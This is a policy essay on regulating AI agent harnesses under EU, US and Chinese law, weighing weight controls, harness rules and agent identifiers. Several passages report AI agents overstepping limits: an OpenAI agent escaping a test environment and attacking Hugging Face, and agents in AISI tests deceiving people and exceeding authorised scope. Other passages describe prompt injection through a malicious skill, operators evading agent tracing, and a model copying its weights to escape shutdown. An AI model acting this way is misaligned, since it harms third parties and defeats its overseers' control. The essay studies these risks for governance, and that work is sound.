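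It is less clear who provides the AI system. Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". OpenClaw's download contains no model, so it arguably infers nothing until the operator connects one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat a company that offers an AI agent under its own name as a provider, even if the agent is free. But their example is a product that customers can use "without the need for modifications or additional components", whereas OpenClaw needs a model.

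The Foundation seems a better candidate for provider than the freelancer. She is arguably the provider because she assembled the working agent for her own use, but that reading would turn everyone who pastes in an access key into a regulated developer. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. For Claude Code, the provider is clearly Anthropic, which supplies the model and the harness together under its own name.

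The freelancer is also a deployer (someone who uses an AI system under their own authority) because she uses the agent for work. If she used it only to sort family photographs, the Act would give her no duties as a deployer. Even as a deployer, she has few duties unless she uses the agent for a high-risk purpose.

### How far does the open-source exemption go?

If the Foundation is the provider, it can rely on an exemption. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences", with exceptions for prohibited practices, transparency duties and high-risk systems. OpenClaw's MIT licence meets that description, but inno3, a French consultancy, reads the exemption as also requiring free components or models. On that reading, OpenClaw would be exempt when it runs an open-weight model under a free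 licence but not when it runs the freelancer's closed model, although the Foundation publishes the same code in both cases.

The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's current *Article 50* page, providers must design a system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The freelancer knows, but a client who receives an email from her agent may not. Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, but neither duty would have stopped the upload. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2026 as the marking deadline for systems that were on the market before August.

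High-risk status would bring much heavier duties. It applies to certain AI safety components and products, and to systems intended for listed uses in areas such as employment, education and essential services. Adding up invoices is not a listed use. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the way a provider describes a system can make it high-risk. If the provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help if the provider's examples promoted those uses.

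A personal agent fits that description well. OpenClaw could lose its exemption because its publicity was too general, even if nobody used it for recruitment. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's description of the high-risk category as "limited and proportionate", since almost any capable agent can rank job applications. The Commission published the draft for consultation in May, and the final version may be narrower.

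Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, and arrange for human oversight and cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues say that one of the main cybersecurity problems for agents is keeping their privileges to a minimum, with limits enforced outside the model. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. OpenClaw's default of no sandbox and no approval prompts would be hard to defend under these rules.

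None of that helps the freelancer, because the high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, citing delays in technical standards and national supervision. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. CERRE (2025), a European research centre on regulation, also points out that when a serious incident involves an ordinary use, or a model without systemic risk, the model's provider has only limited duties to help reduce the risk afterwards.

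### What happens when someone adapts the agent?

Suppose the freelancer starts a recruitment agency and uses her agent to rank applicants. She has changed the agent's intended purpose, so she becomes the provider of a high-risk system and will have all of a provider's duties. The amended wording on the European Commission's *Article 25* page requires the original provider to give her technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

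The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The Foundation could do this in a sentence, although the draft guidelines suggest that its publicity would have to be consistent with that statement.

Companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must also sign a written agreement to give its provider the help it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The exemption is fair to a volunteer who has never heard of the recruitment agency. But the agency could be legally responsible for a harness whose makers have no duty to help it, so it would have good reason to buy a supported version from a company willing to sign a contract.

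### The Cyber Resilience Act and secure defaults

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates the security of software and connected devices, comes closest to regulating the setting that mattered in the freelancer's case. It requires manufacturers to supply products with a "secure by default configuration". A commercial supplier that shipped an agent with full access to the user's files and no sandbox would have to explain how that met the requirement, which applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

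A manufacturer has these duties only if it supplies its product as part of a commercial activity. inno3 notes that publishing code in a public repository is not commercial in itself, but finds it unclear whether sponsored projects and code inside commercial services count as commercial. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, clarify part of this. Accepting donations without intending to make a profit is not a commercial activity, so OpenAI's donations alone should not make the Foundation a manufacturer.

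The Foundation is more likely an open-source software steward, a category with lighter obligations. Article 3(14) defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose includes "systematically providing support on a sustained basis" for open-source products intended for commercial activities. Large companies already build products on OpenClaw, and supporting the project is the Foundation's whole purpose.

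A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. It must also cooperate with the authorities and has some reporting duties. It doesn't have to provide secure defaults, and the authorities cannot fine it for breaking the rules. The EU thus recognises that a foundation influences security, but lets the Foundation decide the most important setting.

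A company that sells a product containing OpenClaw is a manufacturer and must check the open-source components it uses. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it has written. This partly addresses Steinberger's complaint about companies that keep private forks and contribute nothing back, because they would at least have to share their security fixes.

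### Who would compensate the freelancer?

The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products, even if they were not at fault. It explicitly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably protects the Foundation. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for a defect in the software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not liable.

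The freelancer's claim would fail even against a commercial harness maker. The Directive covers "destruction or corruption of data", but the criminal only copied her files. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, and it does not cover purely financial losses, such as a client's loss if the criminal empties their bank account. A private user whose commercial agent deleted her family photographs would have a much better claim, because that data was both personal and destroyed.

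That leaves ordinary national law, under which the freelancer would generally have to prove that someone's fault caused her loss. The European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims over AI more uniform across the EU but withdrew it in 2025. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* reports no replacement. The Foundation would point out that its documentation tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code, and the model company would say it controlled neither the skill nor the sandbox.

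The freelancer has her own duties under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. She is responsible for her clients' personal data because she decides how and why to use it. She had to protect it with appropriate security, and she must normally report the leak to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it. The Foundation does not become responsible for that data by writing software that runs on her laptop.

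ClawHub is probably a hosting service under the EU's Digital Services Act, because it stores files that other people upload. A host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, and the AI Act leaves this protection unchanged. ClawHub must let people report illegal skills, and it risks liability if it leaves one up after learning what the skill does. It has no general duty to scan skills in advance. Scanning voluntarily does not remove the protection, but ignoring a clear finding of malware could.

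| Party | Main EU duties in this case | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Document the model, and manage its risks if they are systemic | Whether the harness is safe |
| Volunteers who write the harness | Almost none | Which defaults they choose |
| Foundation | Transparency, if it is the provider; a security policy from December 2027, if it is a steward | Whether the sandbox is on |
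| Marketplace | Accept reports, and act on illegal skills it knows about | Whether to scan before publication |
| User | Protect clients' data and report the leak | Which technical protections to use |

A company that sold the freelancer a finished agent would have many more duties than the Foundation. This is reasonable insofar as the company earns money from her and can afford to comply. But it also means the version with the weakest default protection can face the lightest rules.

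### The United States and China

Two American state laws on the most powerful models do not extend to harnesses. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers who have "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also regulates the developers of frontier models. A foundation that makes a harness but trains no model is outside both laws, however much damage an agent using the harness does.

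The California law would do little about the freelancer's model company either. It focuses on catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It could still affect a frontier developer's harness. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally, and a serious account would have to describe the permissions and monitoring around those models.

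The US standards institute, NIST, has addressed agents more directly. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments on how to secure them, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards. NIST's cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on agents' identities and permissions, which are largely handled by the harness and the services it connects to. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but a government department or large customer can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

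China has acted on OpenClaw by name, mainly through the organisations that use it. In February 2026 Reuters reported a warning from the industry ministry that badly configured installations were exposing users to attacks and data leaks. It advised organisations to check which installations were reachable from the internet and to strengthen access controls. In March Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Such notices don't depend on who counts as the harness's provider. They work because employers control their office computers, so they would not protect a freelancer on her own laptop.

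The export controls that China proposed in October have a different purpose. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, some of them for agents, but exempts technology already released as open source. The controls would therefore not cover OpenClaw's published code. They might affect a Chinese company that wanted to sell an unpublished harness abroad, but they would not make anyone's agent safer to run.

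### Should the harness need its own approval?

In the United Nations University report, Liu argues that most existing rules were written for models alone or for whole AI systems. An institution that approves either may also be approving a harness configuration that nobody has described. Liu proposes separate decisions on the model, the harness configuration and the application.

Liu's example of an agent that sorts case reports for a humanitarian agency shows the difference between approving a model, a harness configuration and an application. The agency might approve a model because it handles the languages people write in. Approving the harness configuration would mean deciding what the agent may do. In Liu's design, it can read authorised sources and write only to a structured case file, it has no general internet access, and two people must agree before any action that affects someone's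 status as a beneficiary. Approving the application would mean deciding whether the agency should use an agent for this work at all.

In the freelancer's case, the second decision would have been the useful one, because a reviewer who saw that an invoice agent could contact any server on the internet would have had reason to object, however good the model was. Liu wants the paperwork for this decision to list the agent's tools, permissions, sandbox, memory files, model providers and record-keeping rules.

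A list of settings does not prove that they work. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes turning legal duties into checks that the harness makes as it runs. A duty of human oversight, for example, could become a rule that the agent must wait for approval before certain actions. For every action in the log, an auditor should be able to tell which rules applied, where the harness checked them, what the result was, and how the harness responded. In a simulated purchasing task, repeated 50 times, the design allowed no breaches of the strict rules when those rules were defined exactly. Breaches returned when Besanson introduced errors into the rules or their enforcement. Besanson adds that the method does not certify legal compliance, because a harness can perfectly enforce a rule that misinterprets the law.

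Separate approval would add less to the AI Act than Liu suggests, because Liu's own definition of an AI system includes the harness, and substantially modifying a high-risk system already has legal consequences under the Act. The main benefit would be a new decision whenever someone gives an approved agent a new tool or removes its sandbox, even if the model and the application stay the same. Separate approval would apply only where somebody has the authority to withhold it, as in a ministry or a hospital, and not to the freelancer, who approves her own software.

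### Cost, changing code and volunteers

Small institutions could struggle to pay for reviews, since Liu estimates that building a competent harness already costs about as much as running the model. Liu therefore proposes matching the review to the risk. An agent that only reads internal documents would need much less scrutiny than one that sends messages or changes databases. Institutions could also share reference designs, so that a small charity would not have to start from nothing.

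Liu also recommends evaluating the model and harness as a pair, which would bring back most of the work that separate approvals avoid. With 19 models and four harnesses, there are 23 things to approve separately but 76 pairs. A sensible compromise would be to review credentials, network limits and logs once for each harness configuration, since these should hold with any model, and to test only the pairs that an institution plans to use.

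Harness code also changes too fast for a traditional review. OpenClaw would have changed substantially before an assessor finished the report. An institution could instead approve a configuration together with a set of automatic tests, and run the tests before it installs each release. If a test showed that a new release let the agent reach a forbidden server, the institution would keep the old version. The tests would catch only the failures that somebody had anticipated.

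An agent's capabilities can also change without an update. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent able to write code can create its own tool for sending email and so avoid the one its owner controls. Its capabilities would then differ from the approved ones. An approval should therefore depend on limits that the agent cannot change, such as a network filter that also blocks the new tool.

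The objection about volunteers is stronger. A volunteer who fixes bugs cannot commission an audit, and might stop contributing if a law required one. Lawmakers can avoid this by placing the duty on the organisation that uses or sells the agent, as the Cyber Resilience Act largely does. The July amendment to the AI Act offers another model. It bans certain systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, including open-source ones, but what a provider must do to correct misuse depends on how it released the system. A company that runs a service may therefore have to monitor for misuse in ways that the publisher of downloadable code could not.

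Unlike a volunteer, the Foundation has paid staff and wealthy sponsors. A law could require a foundation with such resources to release its software with the sandbox on, while exempting individual contributors. The freelancer could still turn the sandbox off, but she would no longer take on the risk by default.

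## Is the harness a better place to intervene than model weights?

A law requiring a foundation to ship its software with the sandbox on would be unusual, because most AI law is about models and their training data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scores six regulatory regimes, including the EU's AI Act and China's rules, on how well they cover each layer of an AI system. A score of 0 means no provision covers the layer, and 3 means a specific, enforceable duty does. The model layer averages 2.3, while the agent layer scores 0 in four regimes and 1 in the other two. These scores are one study's judgement, but they are consistent with American and European law. Lawmakers could fill the gap with duties on harnesses, or they could decide that the model is the right target.

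### Why govern the weights?

Only a few organisations can train the strongest models, so a government can find and inspect them all. Safety training also stays with the model when the harness changes, so a model that has learned to refuse to write malware will usually refuse in Claude Code, in OpenClaw and in a new harness.

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can also refuse access. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), such a company can monitor use after launch, filter requests with classifiers (programs that detect dangerous content), ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model.

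Providers can use these powers against some of the people who most want to avoid them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who combined Claude Code with GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Both attackers could have run an open-weight model, but presumably found hosted models better or easier to use. Every request they made went through an account that a provider could close, although in the Mexican case nobody closed it in time.

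Model providers often can't tell that anything is wrong, because they see only the calls to the model. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's server. The provider receives ordinary questions about prices, while the harness sends the excess traffic. Better safety training would not help much, since nothing in the text looks harmful.

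### How long does control of the weights last?

Once a developer releases a model's weights, people can copy them, pass them on and run them on private machines. AISI points out that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor users or withdraw the model. Refusal training remains in the weights, but anyone who has them can often reverse it easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals just by trying again a few times.

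A government therefore has to act before release, and the US government has done little about open models so far. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the government debated banning open weights and decided against it. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

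If nobody restricts open releases, controlling the best closed models only helps until open models match them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on 3 December by finding when a closed model first reached the best open model's score. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts from public releases, so the labs' private models may be further ahead.

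The gap looks wider in hacking. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap with a newer open model, GLM-5.3. The gap also depends on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

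Compute controls are meant to act earlier, by limiting who can get advanced chips or by attaching duties to models trained with a lot of computation. Chips are easier to track than files because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones. But Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which came out about six months earlier. The two scored about the same on Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI calls the Grok figure speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Kimi K2.5 needed only about a ninth as much computation. Kimi K2.5 also falls below the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

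Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, in August 2025, models that fit on consumer graphics cards were matching frontier performance within a year. Compute controls can slow down the development of new models like Kimi, but they can do very little about copies of models already released.

### Reviewable edits

The model provider can't see the flood of requests to the other company's server, but whoever runs the harness can see them and cap them. This visibility is Liu's main technical reason for governing the harness separately. The harness's maker can also add a cap in the next release without retraining the model.

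Akhtyamov (2026) argues in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* that a bank should freeze its agent's weights and let the agent improve only its harness. Banks want agents that adapt when the rules change, but a supervisor needs a record of each change to the agent, with its cause, a test result, an approval and a way to undo it. Retraining alters a huge number of weights at once, and nobody can break the result down into named changes. A harness edit is a change to text that a supervisor can read and the bank can reverse.

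The paper tests this in a simulated bank that screens companies against watch lists. At first, the bank flags a company if a listed person has a stake of at least 25%. The supervisor then reinterprets the rule. In one version, the bank must multiply the stakes along a chain of owners, so a person who owns half of a firm that owns 40% of the applicant has only a 20% stake. The old harness now raises too many false alarms, and a program proposes edits to fix it.

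Every edit has to pass a gate with two conditions, which the program checks on past cases relabelled under the new rule. The first concerns the kind of error that the edit is supposed to fix:

ĝ = (b − c) / n

Here n is the number of cases where that error is possible, b is the number of errors the edit removes, and c is the number it adds. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the improvement ĝ must be above zero, and the edit may make at most 0.5% of previously correct decisions incorrect.

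Under one proposed edit, the bank would ignore people on formal lists. Across 4,561 cases, the edit removed 287 false alarms and added 4, a net improvement of 6.2%, so it met the first condition. But it also turned 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9%) into errors, mostly by clearing people the bank should have flagged, so the gate rejected it.

Across 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 edits, and none of them increased errors on a separate set of cases. Without the gate, the program accepted any edit that reduced the errors people had noticed. It admitted 550 edits, 309 of them harmful, and in 49 runs the bank ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. The harmful edits got through because analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so an agent that stopped flagging people appeared to be improving.

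This is good evidence for testing edits on complete records, but weaker evidence about real agents. The experiment used no language model, only a fixed rule in place of the agent and a random search in place of the proposer. Akhtyamov also admits that the separate cases were too similar to the gate's own cases to be a hard test. The gate rejected the exactly correct edit 25 times. A person also had to write the new rule first, because the gate rejected every edit with the old labels.

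A readable edit can still be unsafe, because a supervisor can read what changed and be wrong about what the agent will do. In the simulation, a program applies the edited number or clause exactly, but in OpenClaw an edit may change a sentence that a model interprets. Johnson and Naimi found that the same written procedure helped some models and hindered others. Akhtyamov's design also does not prevent a provider from updating a hosted model while the harness stays the same.

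*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes describing harnesses in a standard form that auditors could examine directly. Reviews would take less work, since auditors wouldn't have to learn each maker's code. But the paper notes that harnesses reassemble prompts and tools while they run, so auditors would have to check the running agent as well as its description.

### How easily can someone replace a harness?

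A supervised bank has to use the harness it submitted for review. Most other people can fork OpenClaw or write something simpler, and doing so gets easier as models improve at programming. Akhtyamov cites several systems in which agents already rewrite their own harnesses to score better. Someone with a capable open-weight model can therefore ask it to build an unrestricted harness for itself.

Having many makers is a problem even when they all mean well. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a "many-hands problem", in which responsibility for a risk is spread across so many parties that the risk becomes difficult to manage. It also criticises laws that regulate technical components instead of shaping how agents operate in practice, and recommends looking at the tools, permissions and interfaces an agent can use. This argument is mostly against relying on rules about weights, but it applies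 equally to a regulator who certifies a harness's code without checking which accounts the harness can reach.

### Agent identifiers and other shared infrastructure

A third approach puts controls outside both the model and the harness. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, 2025) defines "agent infrastructure" as shared systems and protocols that influence how agents deal with the world, much as HTTPS secures connections to websites. Its proposed functions are to connect actions to particular agents and the people behind them, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm.

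Identifiers are the most developed idea. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for every agent to carry a verifiable identifier, with credentials that are limited in scope, expire, and cannot be transferred between agents. A shop could then check whose agent was placing an order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends an identifier for each running copy of an agent and a log of the whole chain of actions, because a company may run hundreds of identical copies and need to know which one failed.

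*Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) points out that identifying the agent that placed an order does not establish that its owner allowed it to. This is harder to establish when one agent passes a task to another, and *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no technical standard covers such a delegation from start to finish. Criminals also won't register their agents. Services could refuse agents without an identifier, but that would give unregistered agents a reason to pose as people.

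Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace agents that have no identifier. Suppose an agent is sending abusive messages to a company's support desk. An authorised investigator replies with a distinctive code, such as RMA-7T4Q19. When the agent reads the reply, its harness passes the text to a hosted model. The investigator then gives the code and a short time window to the model provider, which searches its logs and finds the account.

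An operator could evade this by having a program paraphrase incoming text before the model sees it. The investigator can respond by putting the signal in information the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of subject and tone, so that removing it would make the agent worse at the task. Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when operators weren't trying to hide, and say the subtler signals also worked against operators who were.

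A 2026 incident showed the need to trace agents. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its tests, but neither company knew the other was involved until they connected their investigations. However, the tracing method covers only agents that use a hosted model, because no provider has a log to search when an operator runs the model on their own machine.

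### Estimating the effect of substitution

All three approaches lose force when people can avoid them. A simple estimate shows how much:

harm prevented = coverage × effectiveness × (1 − substitution)

Coverage is the share of all harm that comes from agents the rule reaches. Effectiveness is the share of that harm the rule would prevent if no users switched to something it doesn't reach. Substitution is the share of users who do switch.

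Suppose a harness rule has a coverage of 0.7 and an effectiveness of 0.5 (invented values). If 5% of users switch, the rule prevents 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 33% of the harm. If 90% switch, it prevents 3.5%. The rule and the software are the same in both cases, so a regulator who tested only the software would not see the difference.

The formula assumes every user causes the same amount of harm. Suppose ordinary users cause 40% of the harm and 5% of them switch, while criminals cause the other 60% and 90% of them switch. The rule then prevents about 15% of the harm (0.4 × 33% + 0.6 × 3.5%). But if one user in twenty is a criminal, only 9% of all users switch, so the formula would wrongly give 32%.

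It also assumes that people who switch do no more harm than before. But someone who switches from a hosted model to an open-weight one is no longer subject to the hosted model's refusals and account bans. If 90% of users switch and each then does 20% more harm, the switchers add 12.6% to total harm and the rule prevents only 3.5%, so total harm rises by about 9%.

A regulator also cannot choose the three numbers separately. Requiring approval before every action is more effective than requiring it only before deletions, but it also drives more people away. The formula ignores the burden on honest users, and it counts preventing a thousand small losses the same as preventing one disaster that does the same total damage. It also ignores time, so a rule that everyone evades after six months scores zero, even if hospitals used those six months to repair the flaws that attackers would have used.

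### Four cases

Who would want to escape a rule depends on who is causing the harm.

| Case | Governing weights and access | Governing the harness | Shared infrastructure | Who would try to get round a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user hit by prompt injection | Makes the model harder to fool | Limits the damage when the model is fooled | Traces the agent so someone can warn its owner | Few users, unless the rule is a nuisance |
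| Careless company | Catches only what shows in model calls | Limits tools, accounts and traffic | Tells victims whom to contact | Few companies, if someone checks |
| Criminal with an open-weight model | Works only before release | Has almost no effect | Has little effect | Almost all criminals |
| Model pursuing its own aims | Keeps the model on servers that its developer can shut down | Contains the model if the sandbox holds | Helps victims find the developer | The model itself |

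Harness controls work best for ordinary users. A sandbox protects them from attackers, so they have no reason to remove it unless it gets in their way. Training still helps, because a provider can make a model more resistant to prompt injection for all its users at once. But an attacker can keep trying new wording on a trained model, whereas no wording will let an agent send money with a credential that doesn't permit it.

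A company has more to lose from a rule, since approval steps take up staff time, but its customers, auditors and perhaps a regulator can insist on them. Huyut found that for two of the four models in the simulated bank, changing the harness altered compliance more than changing the model did, so a bank that validates only the model could miss the bigger source of error. American guidance on model risk at banks doesn't fill this gap, because it has excluded AI agents since April 2026. For rules that involve arithmetic, such as a 14-day deadline, Huyut recommends ordinary code in the harness, which doesn't miscount the days as the agent and its reviewer did.

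Criminals are the hardest case, and a common one by late 2026. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described AI-driven attacks in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers are combining harnesses built for testing an organisation's own defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Artex, the harness getting the most attention, reportedly played a part in an attack on the European Commission. The NCSC named five others and remarked that "different tools come and go", so a ban on Artex would probably just send its users to one of those.

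Controls on weights have come too late for the models these attackers already hold. Cost won't stop them either, since AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some criminals evidently still want hosted models enough to pay illegal resellers for them, which is more hopeful for providers because they can look for the accounts that resellers use. They will still miss attackers who use open models instead. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that Anthropic's reports on misuse probably understate what the most capable attackers do, because those attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched.

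The most useful measure against these criminals is good security practice, which lies outside the agent. The NCSC says it can prevent nearly all the attacks the agency has seen, and that these attacks are noisy enough to detect easily. Future harnesses may make attacks quieter.

In the last case, the model itself tries to escape the controls. Nobody has shown that a deployed model has lasting aims of its own, but incidents have tested the same defences. In 2026, AISI ran seven models on simulated networks in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. UKTN (2026) reports that agents tried to attack real software supply chains, deceived and targeted real people, and collaborated with other agents. The agents had been given hacking tasks, so this isn't evidence of independent aims, but they went well beyond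 what AISI had authorised.

AISI's virtual machines isolated the agents from its other systems but left the internet open, so they protected AISI better than they protected anyone else. Stricter network limits would have helped but made the test less realistic. The weights matter more here than in any other case, because the developer can shut the model down after an escape as long as the weights stay on its servers, but a model that copied its weights elsewhere could keep running in a harness it built itself. UK Defence Journal quotes the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, calling the recent unsanctioned and sometimes deceptive behaviour of frontier models "a serious reminder" of the risks.

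### What each side can answer

Supporters of governing weights can reply that a harness blocks bad behavior without fixing its cause. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) warns of "superficial alignment", in which an agent outwardly obeys a rule but the source of the problem remains. A model trying to leak a file may find a route that no permission gate covers, and a more capable model can find more such routes. This is a serious objection to relying on harnesses for the most capable models. However, the paper puts much of today's safety training in the same category as guardrails, because both mainly shape outputs. A developer who controls the weights could fix the source of a problem, but so far nobody has a reliable way to do it.

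Supporters of harness controls can reply that model companies are already losing control. Lawfare describes free open-weight models as extremely useful for organising cyberattacks, even when they are less capable than frontier models. Restricting only closed models also takes tools away from defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Even a few months' delay would help hospitals.

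That reply is a good argument against relying on weights alone, but it doesn't show that harness rules would stop the criminal, who can use the same open models to avoid those rules just as easily.

### When do the levers reinforce each other?

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) expects several layers together to reduce harm more than any one alone, because one layer can catch what another misses. It proposes simulations to compare combinations. How much a second layer adds depends on whether the same people avoid both. If two measures each prevent 33% of the harm and fail independently, together they prevent about 55% (1 − 0.67²). If the second stops only what the first already stopped, the total stays at 33%. A sandbox and a hosted model's refusals can fail independently for an ordinary user, but a criminal who downloads an open model and an unrestricted harness avoids both.

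Some combinations of measures do more than add a second barrier, because one measure supplies what another lacks. A harness review becomes outdated when the provider changes the model. The Singapore Consensus would have model developers announce material changes so that agents' credentials get checked again, and a bank could rerun its harness tests after the same announcement. Tracing an agent by a planted code requires the provider's account logs, so keeping the strongest models on providers' servers makes that part of the shared infrastructure work. Anthropic also ties model access to a particular harness by requiring other platforms to run Claude Code unmodified.

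The levers can also work against each other. If providers make hosted models too expensive or restrictive, some users will move to open ones, and investigators will lose the logs that could have traced their agents. A strict rule on hosted models therefore makes the most sense when the closed model is much more dangerous than the best open one, as it may be for a few months after a big advance in hacking ability.

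Those months help only if defenders use them. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Delaying the release of such a model would give Firefox's developers time to shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it. If they didn't shorten it, the same attacks would work when the model came out.
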